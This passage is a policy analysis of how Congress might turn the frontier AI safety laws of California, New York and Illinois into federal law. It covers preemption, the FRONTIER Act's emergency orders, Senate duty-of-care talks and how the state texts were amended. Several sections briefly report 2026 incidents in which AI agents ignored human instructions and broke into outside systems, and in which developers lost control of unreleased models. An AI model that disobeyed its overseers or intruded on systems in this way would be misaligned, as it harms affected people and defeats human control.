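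The state offices aren't required to designate a federal law, and California needs a regulation to do it, so companies would probably report twice in the first months. SB 53's clause also covers only incident reporting. A developer would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports for California, although it could use the same documents to satisfy both governments.

The FRONTIER Act would share enforcement differently, by letting state attorneys general opt in. They could opt in separately to the bill's transparency and reporting rules and to its rules for independent verification organizations, and each opt-in would cover the reports and referrals made under those rules. An attorney general who opted in could read a report about a stolen model and sue for the federal penalties, even in a state without a frontier AI law, such as Ohio.

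The opt-in lets states enforce the federal rules but not write their own. If the Under Secretary issued weak requirements for frameworks, state attorneys general could enforce nothing stronger. A reluctant US Attorney General could also stall a state's case by taking up the same violations. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the framework rules, but it neither requires opt-in procedures nor sets a deadline for them. Congress could fix that. It could also put the opt-in into a law that sets only a federal minimum, since the opt-in doesn't depend on preemption.

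### How much of a patchwork would remain

The main objection to a federal minimum is that it would keep the patchwork of state laws that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to prevent. So far the state laws differ mostly in how much they require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

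A company can usually satisfy all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Reporting an incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California and Illinois, and a machine-readable risk summary written for Illinois can go on the same website as the company's other disclosures. The same approach would work with the federal bill. SB 53 requires frameworks to show that they align with national and international standards, as Brookings explains, and the July FRONTIER Act asks for much the same thing.

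Some duplicate requirements would remain, such as the ownership statements and the summaries of risks from internal use, and New York's new office could add more by regulation. Three attorneys general could also interpret the same sentence differently, and a company might not know which interpretation was right until a court ruled. These burdens are real but modest for companies with revenue above $500 million.

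A stronger objection to a federal floor than the patchwork of state laws is that the strictest state would set the national standard if developers followed its rules everywhere. Utah voters would then live under California rules they had no say in. Maloy evidently thinks this is worth accepting so that Utah can write its own rules. A member of Congress from a state that never plans to regulate frontier AI gains less from this arrangement.

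A federal floor could cause the most trouble for audits, because if states set conflicting qualifications for auditors, a company couldn't resolve the conflict by following the stricter state. Congress could address this by setting a single national standard for who may audit a frontier developer, while leaving states free to require more frequent audits, wider disclosure or faster incident reports.

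## The cases against copying the state laws: too weak, or too burdensome

Supporters of a federal ceiling and supporters of a federal floor both want Congress to enact duties much like those in California, New York and Illinois, but two other camps don't. Many safety groups and some senators of both parties think disclosure rules would be far too weak a response to a disaster. The Trump administration, several free-market scholars and part of the technology industry think the state laws regulate the wrong thing, and that Congress would be especially likely to regret copying them in a panic.

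### Publishing a risk and proceeding anyway

Suppose a large developer tests a new model and finds that it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a virus more dangerous. SB 53 requires the company to summarize that assessment in its transparency report, and California could penalize it for lying about the risk. But the company can release the model the same day without penalty, provided its statements are true and its framework allows the release. If the framework doesn't allow it, the company can rewrite the framework and publish the new version with a justification.

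On September 16, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for stronger rules, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluations and a federal floor that states could exceed. They pointed to a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents, and complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

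Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the state laws, since the groups were attacking voluntary commitments and SB 53 is binding. But their demand for government standards does apply, because all three laws let each developer choose its own risk thresholds and mitigations. That demand also goes beyond the main complaint about the June House draft, which was that the draft preempted too much. A bill that preempted nothing would still not meet the letter's demand if companies kept writing their own safety rules.

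### The Senate's duty of care

Senators came closest to such a law in September 2026. Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill for the most advanced models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would have created a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would have let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

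Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* how officials might enforce the duty. The commerce secretary could have asked a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test its products.

The duty of care comes from negligence law, under which courts ask whether someone took the precautions a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. It would close a gap in SB 53, which a company can easily obey by writing a vague framework. Under a duty of care, a company could follow its framework exactly and still break the law by skipping a test that all its competitors ran.

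Deciding what counts as reasonable is the hard part, and Rozen could not determine how the negotiators would have defined it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wanted experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or weapons development.

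The talks gained momentum and then stalled within a month. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that sources described the bill as the only one with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted difficulties ahead. By September 29, the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

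Anthropic was reportedly one obstacle. The company pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed reporting by Punchbowl. If so, the draft probably required little or no public disclosure. It could then have displaced parts of SB 53 without replacing the reports that SB 53 makes companies publish, even though the bill was meant to be tougher.

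Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January, so different people will write the next version. Cantwell has already published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the new majority, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for risks from their products (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan" and suggesting that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves beyond human control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). An agreement among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would have to pass before the new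 Congress meets, or the bill would have to be reintroduced.

### Government tests before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act does have a published text. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, and require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

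Companies would have to take part in the tests, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach. It asks the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Under the bill, companies would no longer control the tests, but release would not depend on the results. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI legislation.

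Other proposals rely on lawsuits. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in the same week as the testing bill. It would treat AI systems as products and let people they harm sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. A House Democrat released a similar draft on the day Cantwell published her framework. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that Hawley's new AI bills would set back American AI and the economy. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful and compensates victims, but courts usually act only after the harm has occurred.

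The most far-reaching proposals would stop some development altogether. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, Gold reported, while Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

An official can learn of a danger through the state disclosure laws but has no power to stop the model. Section 8 of the House's FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce that power.

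The rest of the July bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out how a case would reach the Secretary. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must keep an independent verification organization engaged at all times. That organization judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. No state law requires that judgment. If inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the organization has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Incident reports could also alert officials, and after one the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment.

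The Secretary could then issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, with a hearing on demand, followed by a renewable 90-day final order, subject to court review. If the final order took effect as soon as the provisional one expired, a model suspended on March 1 could stay suspended until mid-July without a renewal. These time limits distinguish the House bill from the ongoing injunction power that Anthropic reportedly opposed in the Senate.

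The bill's definition of "imminent" is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this definition could let the Secretary act because the risk exists today, even if the harm might be a year away. A company would surely argue for a narrower reading in court. Congress could avoid that dispute by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

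The bill's penalties for withholding information are also much heavier than the states'. Breaking its reporting or assessment rules can cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A company that hid an incident for 30 days after the deadline could owe $30 million. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

Emergency orders still have weaknesses. The Secretary could decline to issue one, and no other federal official could step in. If a developer has already published a model's weights, an order can't remove the copies from other people's computers. Outside an emergency, the bill itself comes close to letting a company record a risk and proceed. A developer would have 14 days to tell the verification organization how it has responded or will respond to recommended corrections, but the Under Secretary's future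 regulations would determine when the developer has to make them.

### Why the stronger proposals still need the state text

Disclosure would still be necessary under any of these measures. A commerce secretary who asked for proof of reasonable steps would want the risk assessments, security procedures and records of outside testing that SB 53 already requires companies to describe. A judge reviewing an emergency order would want much the same evidence. Disclosure also covers dangers that a power to block releases would miss, such as a model that escapes its developer's control before release.

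The state text also has the practical advantage of already existing, and companies have followed California's version since January. No draft of the Senate's duty of care ever appeared in public. After an incident, Congress would have to define reasonable care itself or leave that to agencies and courts, and neither option would produce clear rules within weeks.

That readiness could also tempt Congress to pass only the easy part. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, urged lawmakers in September to show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection," according to Gold. A company that preferred reporting rules to a duty of care could make the same appeal. Critics who consider disclosure too weak therefore have a good case against a federal law that consists only of SB 53, but a much weaker one against using SB 53 as the reporting chapter of a larger law, particularly since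 Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act already contains text for an emergency power.

### One state's preferences for the whole country

The opposite case begins with California's power to set rules, in practice, for people in other states who had no vote on them. In *1,000 AI Bills: Time for Congress to Get Serious About Preemption* (2025), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to take charge before state bills multiplied.

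The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants states to punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and Congress to set the rules for building models. By that standard, SB 53 is the wrong template even if its duties are light, because it regulates developers for what might happen rather than users for what they have done. The firm invests in many AI start-ups, so it would benefit from lighter rules. But its distinction between use and development has some merit, because a state can prosecute local fraud without affecting people in other states.

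President Trump adopted much of this position in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. Its targets included laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. But the order left room for federal disclosure rules, because it also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

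The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026 as recommendations to Congress, argued more explicitly that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules and recommended relying on existing agencies and industry standards instead. That position conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would create a new Under Secretary with wide rulemaking powers. After the June draft, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise similarly told reporters that federal preemption of "bad local policies" was important, according to the Miami Herald.

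The complaint that California is imposing its preferences on other states largely disappears if Congress enacts the text. Members from Texas and Ohio could amend it or vote against it, and the resulting law would have a national majority behind it. The constitutional objection that one state is burdening interstate commerce would also disappear, because Congress has the power to regulate that commerce. The First Amendment objection would remain, because the amendment limits Congress as much as it limits California.

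A more modest version of the complaint also holds. The 10^26 threshold and the 50-casualty definition of catastrophe came out of bargaining among state legislators, governors and companies. If Congress copied them in a hurry, members might vote for them without examining them. Congress can address this by checking the text before an emergency, now that it has several versions to compare.

### Burdens now, harms that may never come

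Thierer has long objected to regulation based on hypothetical dangers. *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, argued that a society that plans only for worst cases will miss many of the best outcomes. This argument clearly applies to the state laws, because they center on catastrophic risk and no frontier model is known to have caused a disaster on that scale.

The burdens, by contrast, begin immediately. Engineers and lawyers have to write frameworks, track incidents and prepare reports, which takes time from other work, including safety research. Public reports can also help attackers, and a cautious legal department will spend time redacting them and justifying each redaction. An unnecessary federal law would impose these burdens on the whole industry at once, with no state left outside the law for comparison.

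Events in 2026 weakened the claim that the harms are speculative. AI agents ignored human instructions and broke into outside systems, Rozen reported, and in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The hacking is much better evidence than the warning because it shows an actual loss of control, not just a fear of one. But it was far less severe than the disasters defined in the state laws, and it is little evidence about biological weapons. A future incident would likewise be evidence for only some of the rules. A mass cyberattack, for example, would justify stronger rules on cyber risks, but Congress would need separate reasons to regulate other risks.

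The state laws also impose a light burden compared with most regulation based on hypothetical harm. They ban no model, and developers below the $500 million revenue line have few duties. Even a16z accepts some disclosure. Its December 2025 roadmap for federal legislation proposed that developers of base models publish facts such as who built a model, when they released it and what they intend it for. SB 53 requires little more in a smaller developer's transparency report. The firm's main disagreement with the state laws therefore concerns the catastrophic risk frameworks, which apply only to the large companies.

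The cost objection becomes stronger as Congress adds requirements to the state text. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would pay for a yearly compliance audit and a continuous outside assessment, with a report at least every six months. If an early version of the assessment standards proved useless, every leading company would have to follow it until the Under Secretary revised it. Someone who supports disclosure as an inexpensive precaution could reasonably oppose adding so many untested requirements.

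### Laws passed in a panic

Timing is the most relevant part of this case. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), Thierer described how public alarm about new technology can lead people to exaggerate a threat and adopt hasty rules. A serious AI incident would create the right conditions for both. Members of Congress would want to show that they had acted, and few would want to defend a lighter approach while the victims were on the news. Once companies had built compliance departments and officials had built an agency, both groups would have reasons to keep the law even if it did little good.

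The July FRONTIER Act partly protects against this. Every two years, the Under Secretary must consider raising its thresholds, so the law could cover fewer companies without a new vote in Congress. The bill would be better if it expired unless Congress renewed it by a set date.

A prepared template might also make panic less dangerous. After a disaster, SB 53 and inaction are unlikely to be Congress's only options. If no moderate text is ready, members might turn to Khanna's criminal penalties or Sanders's ban, neither of which any state has tried. People who fear an overreaction therefore have a good reason to help improve the state text in advance, even if they would prefer that Congress never used it. This argument doesn't work for people who think Congress could realistically do nothing after an incident, and the president's own statements give that view some support.

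### How far the administration has moved

The Trump administration has become more willing to intervene since December 2025. It set up voluntary federal testing of frontier models' cyber capabilities, and in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. Like the state laws, both steps are based on the premise that a model's capabilities can make it a national security problem.

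Its view of new legislation has changed much less. On September 14, Trump said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this as a sign that the president would not sign a bill with new AI rules. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, even as members of both parties called for action. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expected Democrats to face stiff opposition after the midterms from the administration, which has a hands-off policy.

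The Fable 5 episode weakens the case for relying on existing powers, because Anthropic got no hearing of the kind Section 8 would provide. A company that fears arbitrary government action might well prefer a statute with deadlines and judicial review. The administration's best reply is that existing powers let it act quickly against a specific danger without imposing permanent paperwork on everyone else. But that works only if officials recognize the danger in time, and mandatory reports would help them do so.

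Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, but Trump will still have the veto, and overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), the incoming majority argues that action is needed because AI is growing rapidly. Unless an event changes the president's mind, Democrats will probably need Republican votes to enact anything stronger than voluntary testing.

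### Questions that divide the positions

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of faster progress. Others turn on facts about the state laws, and the answers could move people from one position to another:

- **Vetting:** Did critics and experts test the state texts hard enough before enactment that Congress could trust them in a hurry? This matters most to those who fear a law written in panic.
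- **Fit with federal law:** Which provisions would work unchanged in a federal statute, and which depend on a state's own courts, agencies and constitution? A copied sentence can have a different effect in Washington.
- **Practical record:** Has California's law changed what developers do, or only what they publish? If it has changed only their paperwork, both sets of critics gain ground.
- **Coverage:** Would the definitions have covered the incidents of 2026, or the disaster most likely to make Congress act? Even strong penalties are useless if the event falls outside the law.
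- **The effect of a crisis:** Would an incident make members more willing to leave state laws alone, or would it give supporters of preemption the must-pass bill they have lacked?

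## How thoroughly the state texts were tested before enactment

If Congress copied the state texts within weeks of an incident, it would be relying on state legislators' earlier checking. CSIS calls the states "testing and vetting grounds" for new policies and says their frontier AI laws have passed public scrutiny. The texts did go through more than two years of argument and heavy lobbying. But New York's current law differs greatly from the bill its legislature debated and passed, and California rewrote much of SB 53 a week before the final votes.

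### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first American bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable for critical harms and required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely. It also called for outside audits and would have made cloud companies monitor their customers' AI development.

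OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z lobbied against California's SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), and eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition. The Center for AI Safety and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports.

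In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In the message, he gave no opinion on liability or the shutdown rule, two of the most disputed provisions.

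Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher who had criticized SB 1047 and whose start-up had a16z's backing. Their final report, published in June 2025, did not endorse any bill. According to PYMNTS's *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025), the report recommended disclosure, incident reporting, outside checks on companies' own risk assessments, and thresholds based on a model's capabilities and effects as well as computing power.

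Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to carry out those recommendations. At that stage the bill let the attorney general replace the computing threshold with another measure, such as performance on benchmarks, and made companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally. It also gained a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Most of this disappeared in two rounds of amendments, on August 29 and September 5. The official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), says the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns." Among other things, they:

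- removed the independent audits;
- replaced the attorney general's power over the threshold with yearly recommendations to the legislature;
- excluded foundation models below the computing threshold;
- raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- made the internal-use assessments confidential;
- limited some types of reportable incident to those that had already caused harm;
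- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

It is much harder to find out who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with the industry group TechNet. When reporters asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions." The legislature also declined to release its records of contacts with industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026).

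Three advocacy groups sponsored the final bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic endorsed it after spending $200,000 on lobbying to influence it. Its chief executive, Amodei, told KQED that Anthropic "actually already does" the safety testing and disclosure in the bill (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Meta called the bill a step in the right direction. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law, and it subpoenaed a lawyer at Encode for documents about SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill outright, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

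Those positions may have been out of date by the time of the vote. The Assembly analysis of September 11 warned that some advocates might not have had time to respond to amendments that had gone into print late the previous week. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

SB 53, the bill Newsom signed, did not address the main objection in his veto message for the earlier bill. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and leaves out smaller models, however dangerous. CSIS points out that the attorney general's power to change the threshold might have helped, but the amendments removed it. The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 requires far less of companies.

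### New York passed one bill and enacted another

Bores sent the leading AI companies a first draft of the RAISE Act in late 2024 and a second in December, before introducing the bill in March 2025. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said some companies replied with substantial comments. California venture capital groups declined to suggest edits, according to Bores, and later paid for campaigns to defeat the bill.

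The bill then changed twice:

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releases that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Main test for large developers | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Same | Revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained from a frontier model's output | Covered | Covered if they cost over $5 million | Not covered as such |
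| Theft of weights reportable before injury | Yes, if it shows increased risk | Same | No |
| Maximum penalty | 5%, then 15%, of training compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included audits and whistleblower protections when it was introduced, but legislators had removed both by June. According to MultiState, Bores's office believed that state labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly attributes the loss of both provisions to the 2026 amendments.

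Of the 79 letters that legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it. Its opponents included Meta, IBM and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z. According to state records, the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by a16z, OpenAI's Brockman and others, had more than $100 million. That was its national total, so it doesn't show how much the committee spent on RAISE, but the committee ran an attack advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. On the supporters' side, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for Governor Kathy Hochul's reelection campaign.

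In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of RAISE with SB 53, almost word for word, as Lapowsky (2025) reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The sponsors had about ten days to negotiate. They restored the 72-hour reporting deadline, obtained a new state office with rulemaking power, and strengthened the wording on frameworks, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the bill on December 19, and the amendments followed in March. The San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from California are about 95 percent the same as the original. Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry association, welcomed the result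 as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy."

### How the bar on unsafe releases fell

The most important provision that New York lost would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk ..." It was in the June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing certain crimes without meaningful human intervention.

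The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for other people's misuse. The harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

SB 53 lets a company publish a finding that its model helps untrained people make a virus more dangerous, and then release the model. Under the June bill, the company would have had to decide before release whether the risk remaining after its safeguards was unreasonable. It would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the attorney general thought the company had judged wrongly, the state could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million and asked a court to order the company to withdraw the model.

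The sentence needed more work. The bill did not define "unreasonable" or assign an agency to define it, and Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on the attorney general's interpretation. Even careful readers disagreed about what would trigger the ban. Transformer said it applied when a company's own tests found an unreasonable risk, while MultiState said it applied when the developer determined that there was one. The bill contains neither condition, so a company that ran no tests could also have violated the ban. Legislators could have fixed the sentence by listing factors for courts to weigh, such as the strength of the safeguards and whether similar models were already available.

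They never got that far, because Hochul's proposal removed the release bar along with everything else. In her approval memo, the governor complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," which is a fair criticism of the word "unreasonable." But the passage that Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* does not mention the release bar. New York dropped it because California had none. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

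Hochul's reasons for insisting are less certain. A person who had seen the proposal told Lapowsky that the super PAC had probably frightened the governor. Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, pointed to recent fundraisers held for Hochul by Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill. Hochul's spokesperson said donations did not affect decisions. Industry pressure was plainly heavy, but Hochul may also have wanted to match a law that companies would soon have to follow anyway.

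For Congress, the lack of a release bar in the state laws is mainly evidence of what one governor would sign in December 2025. Both houses of New York's legislature had passed one, and no company ever showed in practice that it was unworkable, though no one showed that it would work either.

### Audits failed three times before Illinois kept them

SB 1047, the March version of RAISE and the July version of SB 53 all required audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and legislators removed audits from the other two bills, even though Newsom's experts had recommended outside checks. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement in SB 315. CSIS contrasts this with the "fierce opposition" to audits in New York, but does not explain who secured them in Illinois.

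The audit wording improved between New York's draft and the Illinois text. The New York State Senate's March draft required an "independent" audit "consistent with best practices" and defined neither phrase. Illinois set specific rules on auditors' competence, financial interests and fees. An auditor paid only for a favorable report might have met New York's standard but would break the Illinois rule on fees. CSIS worries that imposing duties on outside evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations. Nobody can know whether it will until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

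### What kinds of vetting the texts received

The history best supports the political claim that a large legislature will pass rules like these and leading companies will accept them. The idea also has some Republican support, since the Michigan bill with audits came from a Republican, Sarah Lightner. But Democratic governors signed all three laws, and a draft of Trump's December 2025 executive order called SB 53 "burdensome," according to The New Republic, so a president could still veto a federal bill modeled on California's law.

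Successive amendments also improved the drafting, particularly in the parts that came from California. They excluded public information from the definition of catastrophic risk and protected false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Those exceptions prevent some pointless lawsuits, and Congress might not think of them if it drafted a bill in a hurry.

New York's adaptation was less careful. In the New York State Senate's amended text, the clause that keeps internal-use risk reports out of public records cites section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model," a term the act never defines. A judge could probably work out what the legislature meant in both places, but the mistakes occur where New York rearranged or added to California's text, and Congress would have to do both.

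There is little sign that anyone tested the technical choices thoroughly. Until September 5, SB 53 set its threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned that figure at a committee hearing, and Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The final figure of 50 is stricter but no better explained. The computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California kept it after the governor and his experts had questioned relying on computing power alone.

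The amendments on stolen weights went against technical advice. Thomas Woodside, a machine learning expert at the Secure AI Project, explained that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. A theft is therefore dangerous well before anyone is hurt. The July version of SB 53 required companies to report such thefts, and RAISE did too when a theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. As amended, both laws require a report only if the theft causes death or injury.

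One of New York's deletions had a better technical justification. RAISE originally covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, but New York removed that provision without replacing it. CSIS notes that developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, so a law that named only distillation could soon be out of date.

No legislature can know in advance that a law will survive in court. New York limited its act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. MultiState thinks this limit could help against a claim that the act burdens interstate commerce. A federal law would not need that protection.

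Three similar laws also do not amount to three independent tests. New York's law resembles California's because the governor insisted on copying it, and most of the letters legislators received praised a version that has since been replaced. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect," in which other states moved quickly toward SB 53 once California settled on it. If California made a mistake, the other states may agree only because they copied it.

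### Is agreement a weakness or an advantage?

CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" that the interested parties would agree to. The Assembly's list of amendments supports that description, since almost every major change made SB 53 easier on companies, with the lower casualty threshold a rare exception. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that New York was turning it into a ceiling.

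The best reply is that Congress would have little time to negotiate after an incident. Companies have already raised their objections to these definitions and won many of the changes they wanted, so they would find it harder to argue that the duties were unclear or impossible to meet. Members could vote for the text without new expert hearings on what a frontier model is.

This argument is convincing for definitions, transparency reports and the basic reporting system. It is much less convincing as a reason to limit a federal law to those provisions, because the bargain reflected what companies and governors would accept in 2025. By June 2026 even Anthropic, SB 53's most prominent supporter in the industry, considered transparency insufficient. An incident could also change what others would accept.

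Congress could therefore start from the enacted laws and check the discarded drafts for anything worth restoring. The rule on stolen weights would be one of the easiest to change. If Congress deleted the requirement of death or injury, companies would have to report any unauthorized access to weights, including a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. That change alone would go too far, because an employee who opened the wrong file could trigger a report. RAISE's June text had a suitable limit, which required the incident to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

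## What changes when state text becomes federal law

In both the June 2026 draft and the July FRONTIER Act, House drafters dropped the rule that a theft of model weights must hurt someone before a company has to report it. But neither text includes the limit that New York's legislature passed in 2025, so an employee who opened the wrong file could trigger a federal report. Several of the House's other changes to the state text are also sensible, but each leaves a gap that someone would have to find before the bill passed.

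### What the House copied and what it lost

Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53. Section 111 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which is also the central duty under SB 53. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act repeats those words. Both House texts also follow each element of the states' definition of a foundation model, which must be "trained on a broad data set," "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks."

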